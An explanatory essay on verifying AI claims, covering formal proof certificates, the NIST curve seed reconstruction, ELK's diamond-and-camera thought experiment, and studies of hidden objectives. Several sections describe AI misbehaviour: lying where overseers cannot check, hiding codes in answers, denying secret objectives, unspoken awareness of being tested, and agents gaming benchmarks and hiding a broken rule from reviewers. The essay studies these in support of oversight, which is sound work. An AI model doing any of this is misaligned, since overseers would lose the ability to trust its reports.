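1. Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and all of them obtained the same exported proof.
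3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one? Two independent tools compared the two and found an exact match.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects each step, accepted it. So did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The last answer depends on the checkers being independent. Lean had a bug earlier in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, and a single checker with such a bug can't be relied on. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo, compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A group at Anthropic posted a shortened version of about 76,000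 lines five days after the original, and it passed the same kinds of check.

Almost nobody understands the proof yet. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen hypotheses. According to Torres, on the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, intended for human readers. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. So mathematicians have better grounds for accepting the proof Alpöge released, even though they can't follow it as they can the draft.

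### What the certificate leaves to people

The four questions come from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had posted them eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Computers can answer the last three, but answering the first takes someone who knows what the claim was supposed to be.

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole-number solutions of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as properly formed. This mistake would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement will compile. A mistake that produced a true but trivial statement would be worse, because an AI could then give a valid proof of something nobody had asked for.

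In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 results whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. One of these papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper.

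For some theorems, just reading the statement takes a lot of work. The company Axiom has formally verified the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI wrote the library that contains those definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. But people had written and vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude helped to prove it. A fact is checkable only if the speaker can't alter it, and for a certificate this includes the wording of the claim.

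### A record that already existed

An overseer can also check claims that have to reproduce something already public. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, which many systems use for digital signatures. Each curve came with a "seed", a long number that determines part of the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining how it had chosen them, and some people suspected that it had picked seeds whose curves it could break.

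The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and that neither Solinas nor the colleague who wrote the code could remember the details. The story is coherent, since it explains where the numbers came from, why no record survived, and why the agency might have been embarrassed to explain them. It was also nearly impossible to refute, because however many jokes someone tried without success, the right one could still be untried. Amateur investigators looked for the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer.

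Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. The answer was that somebody had started an ordinary random number generator from the time on a computer's clock, taken its output twenty bytes at a time, and rejected each candidate that didn't give a suitable curve.

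Valsorda wrote a separate program to test this (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). If the generator starts from 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 (UTC), its 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the published curves. Other clock times give the seeds of the other curves in the same family.

The recipe could not realistically have matched these published seeds by coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and each of these seeds is among the first 7,026 candidates after its starting time, so the recipe can produce at most about 440 billion seeds within those limits. A seed has 160 binary digits, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would be on the recipe's list is therefore about 3 in 10³⁷, and the recipe produces several published seeds. The check is just as strong even though Claude could compare its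 guesses with the published numbers as it worked, because there was no realistic way to find a false recipe that fitted them.

About half of the suitable seeds from these runs never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation for this. The match still limits what anyone at the NSA could have done, though it doesn't show what they intended. One theoretical way of planting a weakness required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed. Someone free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first sixteen suitable candidates, would have had barely 30. An AI's overseer may sometimes likewise be able to show that a bad motive couldn't have had the feared effect, without finding out what the motive was.

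### Waiting for events

An overseer can't check a forecast against the outcome when the AI makes it, but often can later. Suppose an AI gives a 90 percent chance to events that happen only 60 percent of the time. One miss is weak evidence of a problem, because a forecaster whose 90 percent forecasts come true 90 percent of the time would also miss one in ten. But if only 12 of 20 such events happen, that result is about 500 times as likely from this AI as from that forecaster.

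Twenty forecasts about next month would therefore be enough to expose it, but forecasts about the 2060s can't be checked in time to help anyone who has to decide now. Testing the claim that a drastic plan is safe is also little help if the overseer can do so only by carrying out the plan. An overseer can use a record of short-term forecasts as evidence about long-term ones, but only by assuming that the AI is equally honest and capable at both.

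Some claims may never be checkable against a record. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions that people would like to ask about a model, such as whether it has an objective it wouldn't admit to, and whether its written reasoning led to its answer or merely rationalizes it. The answers are presumably in the model's calculations, which the overseer can copy in full but can't reliably interpret.

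### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a simple hypothetical case in which an AI has information that its overseers need but can't see. The AI operates complicated machinery in a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The AI tests many series of actions with the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

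People can't follow the actions, so they judge only the video. Some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. But to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one is gone, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The problem is how to get that information out of the predictor. Contrast-consistent search was a later attempt to do this.

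An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into words. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and answers with that.

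| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen showing a picture of it | The diamond | No | Yes |

If people can't detect the screen, they can't include the last row with a correct label in the training data. The two reporters then give the same answers to every question whose answer people know, so their training loss is equal and doesn't favor the honest one. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it also predicts their mistakes.

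A training process could produce the human simulator by rewarding answers that people agree with. The AI would not have to plan a deception, and unlike the burglary suspect, it would have no secret to protect. Its answers would also be consistent with one another and with the video, as long as the person it simulates has consistent beliefs.

Installing more cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it would be sensible. But they don't want to depend on it, because a more capable system might find actions that fool all the cameras. People would also be adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

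### Remedies and counterexamples

The researchers test solutions by having one person propose a way to train the reporter and another try to describe a possible world in which that training would still produce a human simulator. A single such world defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely. In early 2022 they offered prizes for proposals that survived all the counterexamples they had listed so far. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 entries, 32 of which won prizes, and gives new counterexamples to the main ideas.

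| Proposed remedy | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the camera is hacked | The reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers and picks any world that fits the video |
| Penalize large changes in the answers when the state changes only a little | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
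| Penalize using many parts of the predictor | The honest answer may need only the facts behind the video | Predicting what a person will believe may sometimes need even fewer parts |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A reporter that starts out honest might need only small updates to stay honest | A stronger predictor may represent the world in a new way that needs a whole new translation |
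| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | Honest reporters should agree | Human simulators can agree with one another too |
| Train on the answers of ever more careful judges | Their answers should approach the truth | The reporter may learn to simulate a very careful judge whom some tampering still fools |

One family of proposals relied partly on consistency. These proposals would reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some other task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help with this, but the reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, or by using its answers to uncheckable questions as a code. Entrants therefore limited how the reporter could phrase its answers and required the answers to be consistent with one another, which makes a code much harder to construct.

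The Center's reply resembles Schlick's objection to coherence. A reporter can hide its code in details that its other answers don't constrain, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. An overseer could avoid asking about the Moon, but wherever tampering is possible, some relevant details will be just as unconstrained. Even when the question is whether anyone has tampered with the camera, both answers fit the video. In terms of the restaurant alibi, the reporter can still complete its story in many ways and choose among them for reasons unrelated to the truth.

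Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster for the AI than translating its own representation of the world. The main doubt is whether this is true of real systems. If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, a reporter can look for the diamond by checking each position in the room, which seems easier than simulating a person's whole train of thought. A more alien representation might be much harder to translate. The counterexamples show that each method could fail, but they don't establish how often it would.

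Christiano and colleagues hoped in 2021 to make significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year. Nearly five years later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, still cite it as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Researchers have made more progress with practical tools that carry no guarantee. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary words and a second to reconstruct them from the description, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions.

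Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed someone was testing it but didn't say so. Other methods supported the finding. In a separate test, AI agents that could use the descriptions did better than agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

The training resembles the prize proposal in which a reporter helps another AI guess the predictor's state, and in principle it has the same weakness. The reconstruction can be compared with the original activations, but a description whose plain meaning is false could still produce a good reconstruction if its wording contained a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, although they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

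### When the AI knows what the overseer can check

An overseer who can check only a few of an AI's claims may still deter it from lying in the rest if the AI can't tell which ones will be checked. Suppose the AI makes 20 false claims, and each has a 10 percent chance of being one that the overseer can check and does. If the AI can't tell which claims those are, the probability that none is caught is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If it can tell, it can make all 20 false claims about things the overseer can't check, and none will be caught.

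The middle column of this table is for an AI that usually knows which claims can be checked but is wrong about one in a hundred of the claims it thinks are safe to lie about.

| False claims | All escape if placed blindly | All escape if placed with 1% error | All escape if placed knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 1 |

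A clean audit is therefore much stronger evidence of honesty in some columns than in others. Suppose the overseer thinks the AI is equally likely to be honest or to have told 20 lies. If a liar would have placed the lies without knowing which claims were checkable, finding no false claims lowers the probability of dishonesty from 0.5 to about 0.11. If the liar could judge what was checkable with 1 percent error, the probability falls only to 0.45, and if the liar knew exactly what was checkable, it stays at 0.5.

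Even the figures in the blind column are a little too optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that each lie is exposed independently. If a single log would reveal all 20 lies and the overseer has a 10 percent chance of holding it, all 20 escape detection 90 percent of the time. And if one lie is enough to do serious damage, the first row is the relevant one.

Human liars already leave out details that somebody could check, and an AI might be better at judging which details those are. It may have read a great deal about how people audit AI systems, or even have written some of the logging software. Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken belief that it was in a test suggests that models can sometimes tell when people are checking, though it doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result.

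The overseer's best response depends on why most claims go unchecked. If checking them all would take too many resources, the overseer can wait until the AI has committed to its claims and then check a random tenth of them. The AI can't predict a random choice, however much it knows about the subject, so this restores the 0.12 figure. Random selection doesn't help with claims that nobody could check. For example, an AI could tell the truth about every file it edited and lie only about why it edited them.

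Future checks are harder to avoid, because no speaker can be sure what later investigators will be able to do. Whoever ran the random number generator in 1997 could hardly have expected an AI to work out the starting times 29 years later. Overseers can therefore keep detailed logs that they can't yet interpret, including a model's activations. These logs won't expose a lie before the overseer has to act on it, but they give the AI a reason to doubt that any lie about its own workings will stay hidden forever.

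### Does honesty carry over?

If an overseer can't check some claims, they have to hope that training the AI to be honest about the others makes it honest in general. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a version of this. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on two conversations about each. The model answered correctly in one and incorrectly in the other, and in both it truthfully said whether its answer was correct when asked. None of the 770 examples mentioned secret objectives.

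The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep it secret. In one task, the model was supposed to book flights for a group of visitors, but secretly had to use only American Airlines even though the flights cost far more. In another, it had to email the user's location to an outside address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

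Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. With the training, it almost always confessed when it had one, and when it had none, it confessed at most 1 percent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. When the researchers also gave it an innocent cover story to use if it came under suspicion, its confessions were just as detailed in three of the four tasks.

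This is encouraging because admitting a factual slip is very different from confessing to a secret plan. It is also evidence that the model isn't a pure human simulator. The researchers had chosen objectives that an AI monitor would find hard to spot from the transcript, so a model that reported only what such a monitor would believe would have denied having a secret objective.

But the transfer had limits. In the hardest task, the model revealed only 28 percent of the details of its objective. It revealed the least when asked whether it had done anything harmful, partly because some of the objectives were undesirable without being obviously harmful. Even when it confessed to the objectives, it still completed them about as often as before. Most importantly, the researchers had written each objective into the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat text it could read. An objective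 that a model picked up during training might not exist in words anywhere.

The untrained model's denials are also evidence about transfer. GPT-4.1 had presumably been trained extensively to answer factual questions correctly, but this didn't make it honest about a secret it had been told to keep. Lying on instruction differs from choosing to lie, but an overseer would get the wrong answer either way.

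The 2026 study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues contains evidence on both sides. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. One was deception, defined as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. The agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept one more hidden from them. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method scored better on the hidden benchmark than no training. The improvements mostly carried over to longer conversations and larger models.

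When the agents worked on only one benchmark, however, the improvement didn't generalize. A model can apparently learn to do well on one kind of check without changing much elsewhere, as an overseer should expect if honesty on checkable questions is sometimes just skill at recognising them. The agents sometimes gamed checks too, and the researchers excluded 2.4 percent of their 1,601 runs for cheating, which included building training data to imitate the benchmark and hiding a broken rule from the reviewer.

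Neither study tested honesty on claims that nobody can check, and no experiment could, because scoring the answers requires knowing the truth. The closest substitute is to train a model with judges who lack some information that the experimenters have, then test whether the model reports it. Li and colleagues came close to this, using the model's instructions as the withheld information. A stricter version would use an objective the model had learned in training, so it would have no text to repeat. Steinhardt's plan for an oversight model will face the same difficulty. It would train the model on tasks with verified answers, then ask it whether another model has undisclosed objectives. If it reports none, the overseer will have to decide how far its performance on the verified tasks justifies trusting that answer.
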